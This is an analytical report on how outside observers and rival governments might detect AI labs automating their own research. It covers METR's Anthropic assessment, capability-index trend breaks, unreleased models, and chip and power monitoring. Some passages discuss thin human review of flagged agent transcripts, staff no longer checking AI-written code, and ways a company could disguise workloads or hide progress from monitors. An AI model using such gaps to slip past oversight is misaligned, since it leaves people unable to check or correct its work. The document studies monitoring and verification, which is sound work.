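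In August 2026, AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of Anthropic's research work. It led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, but ran none of it fully autonomously. By Anthropic's measure, the company therefore had no recursive self-improvement in August, but the speed of the change is more alarming than the level it had reached. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which the company's research plausibly comes close to full automation by the end of 2027.

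That extrapolation assumes that the step from AL4 to AL5 is like the earlier ones, but it may not be. Claude could lead every task at Anthropic while people still supervised and approved all of it. The count also gives little information about which tasks matter most. If AI fully handled 377 of the 378 most detailed task categories and people kept only the decision about what to train next, the index would be near its maximum, but people would still direct the company. Another weakness is that Claude rated its own contribution, though an outside auditor could check a sample of the ratings against the original records.

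The supervision may also be limited. In the same announcement, Anthropic reported that one of its monitoring systems flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for further checks and passes about 50 to a person. These checks look for misbehaviour and are separate from a researcher's ordinary supervision of a project, but the figures show how little of the agents' output a human safety reviewer reads.

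OpenAI and Anthropic report different measures. OpenAI defines its "automated research intern" by what the system can do, and its 46% figure is its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours. Anthropic's 26% is a share of the work the company actually does. Readers can't rank the two companies from these numbers, because a model could succeed at half of such tasks and lead very little of a company's research, or fail at most of them and lead much of the research if the company gave it only easy work.

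Bodkin and colleagues report that OpenAI also published how often its staff had to intervene in tasks of different lengths. In a recursion, interventions in research would fall to zero. They would also become rare if staff stopped checking the AI's work, and there are signs of that. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying he barely looks at raw code any more. Neither company has said what level of any of these metrics would make it impose limits on itself.

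*A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026), an October article in Time, describes a report that offers a rare outside look at how companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to build self-improving AI. Such looks are rare because evidence about automation comes almost entirely from what companies volunteer, and Toner and colleagues call this evidence patchy.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

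METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, shows what an outside evaluator can learn when a company cooperates. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

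METR calls its access unprecedented. Its list of what Anthropic provided, quoted by Mowshowitz, included measurements from the main stages of training, the compute used in each area, benchmark scores for internal models, the company's own analyses of the speed-up, and forecasts for a future model. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR still could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

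The main public estimate comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. METR found that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Overall, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, and said it would not be surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the speed-up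 on messier work could be different.

Inside access changed the estimated speed-up modestly. Mowshowitz notes that recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had already published, to about 1.9. The access probably mattered more for explaining the speed-up, but the public cannot check that explanation. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers.

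That is a plausible reason, but it makes it harder for companies to reassure rivals through openness, because the records that best explain why a laboratory is speeding up may also help another laboratory do the same. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own conclusions depended on them, so readers know roughly how much they are taking on trust.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

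METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

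If AI is responsible for a doubling of overall progress, it must be speeding up researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra explains that a model's capability depends on both training compute and algorithm quality, so their growth rates add together. Suppose algorithms used to improve at rate *a* and training compute grew at rate *c*. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve at a rate of 2*a* + *c*, which is 2 + *c*/*a* times the old rate. That is three times as fast if the two used to contribute equally, and 2.5 times as fast if algorithms contributed twice as much as compute.

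In the square-root model, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra estimates that the initial acceleration needed four to nine times as much, and that the figure may now be about ten because the easiest discoveries have already been made. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times. The agreement is suggestive, but Cotra's figure comes from a very simple model, and self-reports like the staff's tend to be too high.

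Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI deserves less than half the credit for that acceleration. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, doubling both labour and compute doubles progress, but doubling labour alone raises it by only about 46%. METR's finding about training compute does not refute this objection, because the compute in Tadepalli's model is used for testing ideas. Whether the extra compute counts as a separate cause is partly a matter of definition, because by Tadepalli's own account, a company whose researchers become more productive with AI's help has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments.

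Another reading gives AI an even smaller role. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's thread of short posts, observes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak at the time to be the cause. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when they also began improving about twice as fast. Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale training for reasoning a year later than OpenAI did. This explanation fits METR's view that other factors were at work in late 2025. It fits less well with METR's judgement that AI is the main reason for the speed-up now, but the evidence for that judgement is redacted.

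### What Anthropic told the public

Anthropic's August risk report is a small test of how much an outsider can learn from a company's careful public statements. In it, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which METR had read and which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

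METR concluded in its review that the public report understated the acceleration. "Roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". The published sentence was technically defensible, but a foreign analyst who relied on it would have pictured a slower company than the one METR saw. Anthropic's threshold for dramatically accelerated progress is a doubling, so a figure of 1.97 nearly meets it, and readers told only "not yet 2" could not tell how close the company was.

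Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met that threshold. It based the statement on expectations and its overall pace, and specifically not on what it had observed from current models. Five days earlier, METR had estimated a doubling from observed scores. Both can be right, because METR's estimate covered well-specified tasks and used March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline, while the threshold compares overall progress with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much.

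A threshold that includes expectations can give earlier warning than one based only on results, as long as the company forecasts honestly. But meeting it does not show that a recursion is under way, because the criteria are speed and a plausible link to AI, and a company could satisfy both while people chose every project. A rival that treated the announcement as proof of full automation would raise a false alarm.

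### Why more data may not settle the dispute

Toner and colleagues had anticipated arguments of this kind. At their workshop in July 2025, the participants with strong views fell into two groups. One expected AI research to become highly automated soon and to produce very advanced systems, while the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. The two groups made different assumptions about how AI research works, and Toner and colleagues concluded that new data on automation might not be enough to settle the disagreement.

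People who disagree about how far automation will go can cite the same figures from Anthropic's index. Those who expect rapid automation can take the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months as a sign that the remaining tasks will soon follow. Others who expect a plateau can point out that AI still did none of the work fully autonomously, and that people keep finding new tasks for themselves as AI takes over old ones. Toner and colleagues also describe observers who see the use of AI tools in human-led research as mundane, like the move from paper to spreadsheets.

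Much of this disagreement is about where automation will lead. Better records could help answer the narrower question of whether a particular laboratory's staff still direct its research, even if nobody could agree on what would happen next. Toner and colleagues likewise favour collecting more indicators, despite the difficulty of interpreting them. That narrower answer would not be enough for MAIM, because a state deciding whether to sabotage a recursion also needs to judge whether it is likely to become an explosion, and that judgement depends on the disputed assumptions.

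### The measurement closest to a recursion

A record of the decisions that AI makes without a person comes closest of these measurements to identifying a recursion, because full automation means that AI sets the goals and judges the results. The permission list and the survey of high-stakes decisions measure this directly, whereas faster progress and a higher capital share can have other causes. Only a few decisions would need close attention, mainly which research directions get compute, when a large training run begins, and whether a result is sound enough to build on.

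A permission list may not reflect practice, since it stays the same even if managers start approving everything unread. An inside observer could count how often people reject or change what the AI proposes. A count near zero would be a warning, though it could also mean the proposals were good.

The audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose would help to separate these cases. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible for it to explain its design and findings without help from AI. Bodkin and colleagues intend this as a safety rule, under which work stops if nobody can explain it. The audits could also show that approval has become a formality, since a manager who cannot say what an experiment was for has not really decided to run it. Passing an audit would be weaker evidence that people still direct the research, because they can understand work that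 they no longer direct.

A more direct test, not among the 14 metrics, would be for the staff to stop giving instructions for a few weeks. Agents that depend on people would finish their assigned work and run out of useful things to do, while a fully automated laboratory would keep choosing new experiments and building on the results. A partly automated company would lose weeks of progress, and the test would be dangerous to run on a system that might continue by itself.

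A rival government could not run any of these checks without the company's cooperation. It can use public sources to estimate the number of researchers and the division of compute, but the permission list and the record of overruled proposals stay inside the company.

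## What the performance of published models can show

A rival government cannot see a company's permission list, but it can usually test the company's models, because the company sells access to them. If AI systems take over the research and do it faster than people did, new models should be better than they would have been at the old pace. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to put models on a single scale of capability and found that the method can detect rapid accelerations in progress.

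This kind of test measures only the speed of progress, so it would miss automation that just kept capabilities growing at the present rate. Progress can also speed up for reasons other than automation.

### How a capability index works

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score too high for the test to tell them apart. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports a rapid rise on the hardest tier of that mathematics benchmark, from below 10% for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 to 88% for Fable 5, released in June 2026. After a jump that large, a benchmark can record very little further improvement.

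The Epoch Capabilities Index gets round this by combining many benchmarks, 41 of them in mid-2026. Models that have taken two of the tests show which is harder, so Epoch can compare an old model with a new one even if they have few tests in common. The statistics come from item response theory, which examiners use to compare candidates who sat different papers. In a mathematics index that Epoch built in this way, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

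1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The general index fits the same kind of curve to whole benchmarks.

If *a* is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of a correct answer, and a model two units better has an 88% chance. But improving from three units above the difficulty to five raises the chance only from 95% to 99%. So if Epoch runs short of hard benchmarks, a large improvement in ability might raise scores only slightly.

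Epoch AI scales its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. A single score has no meaning by itself, but a steeper rise in scores over time means faster progress. The scores also do not show whether a model could run a laboratory. In November 2026 Epoch tested six models on real tasks from its own staff's work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two with the highest index scores.

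### Testing for a break in the trend

A curve with enough bends will fit any past data, so analysts need to test how well it predicts later data before they announce an acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests eight curves this way, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, used it to predict the performance of later models, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each fit.

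Epoch ran the test on four measures of capability. On three, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and another, two to three times steeper, for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fourth, a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, so progress on messier work may not have sped up as much.

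The 2024 break also gives a rough idea of how long detection takes. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dated a 90% acceleration to April 2024, using data that ran to November 2025, about 19 months later. Analysts who were looking for a break could probably have found it sooner. The first reasoning models came out in September 2024, five months after the estimated break, so even with hindsight its date is uncertain by several months.

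### Conflicting readings in 2026

Fist and colleagues pointed out conflicting evidence in August 2026. Anthropic's benchmarking put its Mythos models, then its largest, on a new, higher trendline, while Epoch's independent index showed no recent speed-up.

According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the Mythos Preview documentation, Anthropic's version of the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. Anthropic calculated that Mythos Preview, from April 2026, scored about 5.8 points above the trend line through its earlier models. That line rose 13.6 points a year, so the model was about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7, a less capable model that Anthropic released soon afterwards, was only one point above the trend.

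Epoch AI found in its data up to 1 September that the best available score had risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, when the trend line was at 162.0, and no model in the data had scored higher by the end of August.

Both readings can be correct, because Epoch tracks the best score from any company, while Anthropic tracks only its own models. A company that is behind can speed up and overtake the leader without making the record rise any faster. nostalgebraist points out that Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 also shows in Epoch's ordinary scores.

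A rough calculation from Epoch's scores supports this. Anthropic's best models gained about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, and about 22 points a year from then until June 2026. But slopes drawn between two end points are unreliable. The same method gives 18 points a year for the whole industry over the later period, while Epoch gets 14 by fitting a line through 13 record-setting models.

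The main later measurement is METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores were rising nearly twice as fast as before. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* with different selections of models and found that a one-off jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits well. A jump could come from one unusually large model, whereas automated research should keep the slope steep.

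Pretraining loss gives a much higher figure. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. OpenAI published its losses in November. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that these losses had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as they did from 2022 to 2025.

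A lower loss does not reliably mean a more capable model. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later training stage that rewards a model for good answers. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's article, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had a clearly lower loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 but scored lower on Anthropic's index, at 137 against 149.

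Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also argues that a company could make a model's loss look worse at almost no commercial cost. To look worse on a capability index, the company would have to sell a weaker product or lie. He was discussing limits that companies might agree to, but his argument applies equally to a company that wants to hide its progress from a foreign government.

An outsider describing AI progress in 2026 could therefore cite a sevenfold acceleration, a twofold one or none at all, depending on the measure and the companies it covers.

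### How long a clear signal would take

The delay in detecting a speed-up depends on its size. Suppose, for illustration, that models normally land up to three months of progress above or below the trend, and that a cautious analyst waits for an excess of twice that, six months, before concluding that the trend has broken. A laboratory whose progress speeds up by a factor of *m* gains *m* − 1 months on the old trend every month, so the excess reaches six months after 6/(*m* − 1) months.

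The analyst also has to wait for the company to release its models. The table adds a constant release delay of three months.

| Speed-up factor | Time to build the excess | Time until outsiders see it | Progress made by then, in months at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 24 months | 27 months | 34 |
| 2 | 6 months | 9 months | 18 |
| 10 | 20 days | 3 months and 20 days | 37 |

With a factor of 1.25, ordinary scatter hides the change for two years. With a factor of ten, a detectable excess builds up in under three weeks, and almost all of the wait comes from the release delay. Better statistics would therefore help mainly in the first case.

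The assumed scatter is close to what Epoch observes. In June 2026, Epoch's 90% prediction band, the range in which it expects the next record-setting model to land, extended about five points above the trend, or roughly four months of progress. By early December, after half a year without new data in the fit, the upper edge was 6.2 points above the trend, or a little over five months of progress.

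One model above the band would still be weak evidence. If the band is accurate, one record-setting model in twenty will land above it by chance. Epoch's data contain 13 record-setting models between September 2024 and June 2026. If each independently had a 5% chance of landing above the band, the probability of at least one false alarm in those 21 months was about one half. A government that wanted to avoid a false alarm would wait for a second or third model above the band. Record-setting models came seven to eight weeks apart on average, so waiting for each one would add at least that much delay on average.

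The example also assumes that the speed-up arrives all at once. If it grew gradually, the early months would add little to the excess and the wait would be longer.

### Models that companies have not released

A company can choose to lengthen its release delay. Figures Anthropic published in December 2026 give an unusually clear indication of how long the delay is. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4 on the company's index. Three unreleased models scored 175.8 in August, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November.

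Fable 5.2 was still Anthropic's best public model in early December, although the company had had a better one internally since September. The November model was 6.9 points ahead of Fable 5.2, which is about three months of progress at the rate of about 29 points a year that dprkay uses for Anthropic's recent models. Anthropic was using the November model internally, so it could contribute to research.

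OpenAI also had a stronger model that it had not released. It published a loss of 0.732 on its own code for this model, which dated from November, and 0.761 for its best public model, GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures cannot show which company's unreleased model was further ahead of its public ones, because the two companies measured loss on different data.

A company sometimes reveals an unreleased model by publishing the model's work. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reported that on 6 October OpenAI posted papers in which such a model solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers over a sign error. In *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), Mowshowitz wrote that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

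Foreign analysts could conclude that OpenAI had a very strong mathematical model before they could test it themselves. They could tell that the model existed by October, but not how long OpenAI had had it. Its results are also weak evidence about whether people or AI run OpenAI's research, because people chose the problems it worked on, and a mathematical proof is much easier to check than a research strategy.

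A state cannot count on this kind of disclosure. OpenAI gained prestige from the papers, but a laboratory that feared sabotage would have reason to keep such results private. Fist and colleagues warn that automation could widen the gap between the models a leading company uses and the ones it offers the public. If the company kept its best systems for research, the published trend could stay flat or even slow down during a recursion.

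Deliberate restraint could have a similar effect. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and safety, according to 机器之心. An observer could not infer from slower progress after such a pause that AI was doing less of the research.

### Fast progress without a recursion

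DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is the best-known surprise of recent years. It cost considerably less to develop than leading American models, and its release shocked financial markets. Arnold's essay in AI Frontiers quotes a report that senior policymakers in both the Biden and Trump administrations and many leading AI developers said they were surprised. According to the report, this suggested that American intelligence agencies had given no warning.

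DeepSeek's R1 did not advance the frontier on Epoch's scale. It scored 139.7 when the trend stood at about 142.4, which put it two months behind the trend. OpenAI's o1 had scored 142.7 in December. R1 was surprising because DeepSeek had come so close to the frontier for so little money.

A test applied to DeepSeek alone would have given a more alarming result. DeepSeek-V3, the company's previous model, scored 133.1 on 26 December 2024. R1 scored 6.6 points higher 25 days later, a gain that took the frontier more than five months. That is only weeks short of the six-month standard in the example above, so the test would nearly have raised a false alarm. The jump had an ordinary explanation, which is that DeepSeek had moved from a non-reasoning model to a reasoning model. DeepSeek's developers attributed much of the gain to advances in algorithms.

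An analyst could have recognized the false alarm from DeepSeek's later scores. From R1 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro in April 2026, its models gained less than eight points a year, about half the pace of the frontier. A recursion with a large speed-up should have kept its scores rising quickly. Waiting for such evidence avoids a false alarm but gives a real recursion more time.

Human ideas were producing fast progress well before AI could do much research, and that progress is already part of the trend in model performance. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year. An unusually good idea could push a company above that trend for a while, and an outsider who sees only the finished model would have trouble telling whether a person or an AI had the idea.

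In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered several explanations for the jump at Mythos. It might have been a fluke, or Anthropic might have been catching up after lagging on the index. Anthropic might also have used an unusually large amount of training compute, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times larger. A company cannot repeat such an increase every few months, so the effect should fade. Todd also considered whether AI had made Anthropic's researchers about three times as fast, but did not think it had.

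More compute for experiments can also speed up progress, and Epoch estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year. An observer would need to know how the company uses its chips to separate the effect of more compute from the effect of automation.

A company that is behind can also improve quickly by training its models on answers from a rival's better ones, a practice called distillation, which Fist and colleagues want American agencies to help companies counter. Distillation lets a follower raise its scores with little research of its own, so a burst of progress from a follower is weaker evidence of automation than an equal burst from the leader.

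### The gap between American and Chinese models

One way to measure the gap is to find when an American model first matched the best Chinese model's score. In Epoch's data to 1 September 2026, the best Chinese model was Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July with a score of 157.3. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had passed that score on 5 March, with 158.6. By this measure, China was a little over four months behind.

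Other methods give similar answers. Epoch's trend line reached Kimi K3's score of 157.3 in about the second week of February, five months before the model's release. Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 are 5.2 points apart, or between four and five months at 14 points a year. Epoch's 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which on the trend line means a gap of roughly three to seven months. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change in November that lets Epoch compare two models directly, which should make such estimates less crude.

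The choice of company matters too. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 149.2 in April 2026, a level that GPT-5 had passed more than eight months earlier.

These figures may understate the American lead. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, tune them more aggressively to benchmarks, and many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight. The comparison also covers only released models. If the leading American companies have unreleased models about three months ahead of their public ones, the gap between the models each side can use for research is wider than the gap between released models if the Chinese companies hold back less, and narrower if they hold back more.

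A gap of this size makes a recursion harder to recognise from scores in China than in the United States. Suppose a Chinese laboratory five months behind the American frontier doubled its pace while the frontier's pace stayed the same. The laboratory would need five months to catch up, and until then distillation or a good idea could explain its progress as well as recursion could. Copying would remain a plausible explanation until its models were clearly ahead. Chinese analysts watching the leading American company would not have this problem, because the company has no better public model to copy, but they would still have to rule out a larger training run or a human discovery.

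## What chips, power use and data centres can show

The chips used for a model need a building, electricity and cooling from the day they start running, and a rival government can look for these without anyone's permission. Model scores become visible only when a company releases something. In September 2026, Anthropic proposed ways to track AI development and called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (Wheatley, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, 2026).

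Remote observation can give a fair idea of how many chips a rival has, but it reveals much less about whether people or AI systems decide what those chips do.

### Measuring a data centre from outside

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100s (Nvidia chips that analysts use as a common unit) and 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. The analysts had no access to the site. They work out from satellite images how much cooling equipment a building has, which indicates how much power it can use, and combine that with company disclosures and the efficiency of the Huawei chips they believe are inside. Cooling tower fans that look blurred in the images suggest that a building is running.

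Power alone would be a poor guide to computing capacity. Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt. OpenAI had roughly 890 at the end of 2025, based on figures in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). An analyst who measured Horinger's power correctly but assumed it used American chips would credit it with nearly twice its real capacity.

Even a correct estimate would not show what the chips compute. Public statements can also be vague about this. When DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026, Huawei announced that its Ascend chips would support the model, and Reuters later reported that Ascend chips had done some of the training. Cunningham points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that Huawei did not specify which stage of training. The chips might have done the compute-intensive pretraining or only some of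 the less demanding work that follows it.

It can also be unclear whose work a data centre is doing. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI. A photograph of the roof would not show the change. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute from other companies, and Google, which owns about a quarter of the world's supply, devotes about half of its machine-learning compute to its cloud business. For this reason, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) distinguishes the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns.

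### Power draw in training and inference

The pattern of power use over time is more informative than the total. In a large training run, thousands of chips work through each step together and exchange results before starting the next, so their power demand rises and falls in unison. Inference consists of many separate requests that start and finish at different times, so the fluctuations largely cancel out. Fist and colleagues note this difference and add that training typically uses more power overall. They say early evidence suggests that classifying workloads from detailed readings of power, temperature and chip utilisation may be trivial if nobody tries to disguise them.

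Detailed readings of that kind generally come from meters inside a data centre, and the owner would have to allow them. An outsider watching the cooling towers would get much coarser information. A company could also make its training look like inference, or the reverse, though doing so would probably have drawbacks. Fist and colleagues consider it an open question whether monitoring would still work against a company that did this.

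Even a perfect record of power use would probably not show a change from human to AI researchers. AI researchers run on inference, which puts the same kind of load on the chips as a paying customer's coding agent, and both may even use the same model. The experiments that AI researchers run to test ideas, often small training runs, draw the same power as they would if a human had designed them.

Changes in a data centre's load over the day might provide a clue. Customers send fewer requests at night, while chips used for automated research could keep running at full load. However, a company with customers on several continents would also have a fairly steady load, and any company can fill its quiet hours with jobs such as generating training data.

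### Why the physical footprint may hardly change

AI companies use large amounts of compute for work that never appears in a product. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data (training material that models generate) and reinforcement learning all need it. If human researchers already keep a laboratory's chips busy with experiments, the chips will be just as busy after AI starts choosing the experiments.

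Anthropic has published a partial breakdown of its own compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers compute allocation, AI's share of research and the oversight of agents. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, the company estimated that AI-driven research and development used about 12% of its research compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, and safety work about 6%. Both figures are shares of research compute, so they exclude the chips that serve customers.

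The 12% could rise to nearly 100% without any new chips if AI took over experiments that people would otherwise have designed. Anthropic would see an enormous change in its own records, even though its electricity use might stay the same.

Tadepalli points out that a company has reason to expand its research compute as AI makes its researchers more productive. AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. Automation could therefore lead to a visible expansion of the company's compute.

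An observer would struggle to attribute such an expansion to automation, because the leading companies are growing so quickly anyway. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Customer demand is an obvious reason for this growth, as Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

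Earlier data centre buildings at Horinger took about two years on average to go from the start of the shell to roughly full operation, so a company that began automating its own AI research would probably first use chips it already had or could rent.

### A research fleet smaller than the error

Suppose analysts estimate that a rival company has a million chips, give or take 20%. The true number could be anywhere from 800,000 to 1.2 million. If the company used 50,000 chips to run AI researchers, that would be 5% of the estimated total and only a quarter of the 200,000-chip margin of error. At five chips per copy, those chips could run 10,000 AI researchers at once, the number in Hendrycks and colleagues' example.

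Current estimates of AI computing capacity can be off by 20% or more. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them were running if chips take three months to go from sale to operation, and about 12 million if they take six. Epoch's total of 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI would rise by around 25% if it included the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers.

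Analysts can often measure a change more accurately than a total, because a mistaken assumption about chip efficiency affects both the earlier and later estimates. Epoch's estimate for Horinger rose by about 40,000 H100-equivalents between May and August 2026, when one more building began operating. A new site built to hold 50,000 research chips might therefore attract attention. But a company could instead move 50,000 chips from serving customers to running AI researchers, which even an exact chip count would not reveal.

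### Comparing capacity with customer demand

Analysts could try to detect whether a company has reassigned computing capacity to internal work by estimating its total capacity and subtracting what its customers need. They would treat the remainder as available for internal work. Inference capacity far beyond visible customer demand would suggest that the company was using a lot of AI itself.

In the same illustration, suppose customers need 600,000 of the million chips, and analysts know this figure to within 20% too. That leaves 400,000 chips for everything else. If the two errors are independent, they combine to √(200,000² + 120,000²), or about 233,000, so the remainder could be anywhere from about 170,000 to 630,000. If AI researchers ran on 50,000 chips, that would be about a fifth of the error. The remainder also includes chips used for training, experiments and data generation, which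 the company needed before it automated anything.

Customer demand may be even harder to estimate than this example assumes. Outsiders can sometimes find a company's revenue and number of users. To estimate how many chips serve those users, they also need to know how large the company's models are and how efficiently they run, which companies tend to keep secret. Anyone can run open-weight models on their own hardware, so DeepSeek's models could be extremely popular and still put little load on DeepSeek's chips.

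The market in 2026 also makes a conspicuous surplus of computing capacity unlikely. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* summarises an analysis from May in which demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. If a company in that position diverted chips to research, it would probably raise prices, limit customers' use or postpone products, but an ordinary chip shortage would have the same effects.

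The accounting would be more useful for a large site with a steady inference load and no known customers. A government would have good reason to investigate such a site, although military or intelligence work could also explain the load.

### Frontier training runs smaller than outsiders expected

Analysts could also watch for very large training runs, on the theory that recursive self-improvement would eventually need one. In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed how little compute Anthropic's training runs use, which weakened that theory. 机器之心 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. Outside estimates had typically been too high.

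Vladimir Nesov, an outside estimator, promptly lowered his figure for the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), he wrote that he had guessed it took about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute, but now thought it might have been about 25,000. He also pointed out that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶ operations.

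Many existing sites could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. If *N* of these chips average 40% of their maximum speed, the run takes 10²⁶ / (*N* × 4 × 10¹⁴) seconds.

| Chips | H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| The illustrative research fleet | 50,000 | 58 days |
| Huawei's Horinger site, August 2026 | 81,000 | 36 days |
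| Colossus 1 | 300,000 | 10 days |
| All of OpenAI's chips, end of 2025 | 1.7 million | Under 2 days |

Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. By this rough calculation, it could still complete such a run in about five weeks. It might take longer, because the chips are spread over separate buildings and the Huawei chips may not reach 40% of their maximum speed. A Chinese laboratory would also need training methods as efficient as Anthropic's to produce an equally good model.

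Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one training run, even if it put no limit on the pace of its research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expects that as AI does more of the research into algorithms, capabilities may improve faster without much growth in the size of training runs (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). A rival that watches only for record-breaking runs might therefore never detect that a developer has automated its AI research.

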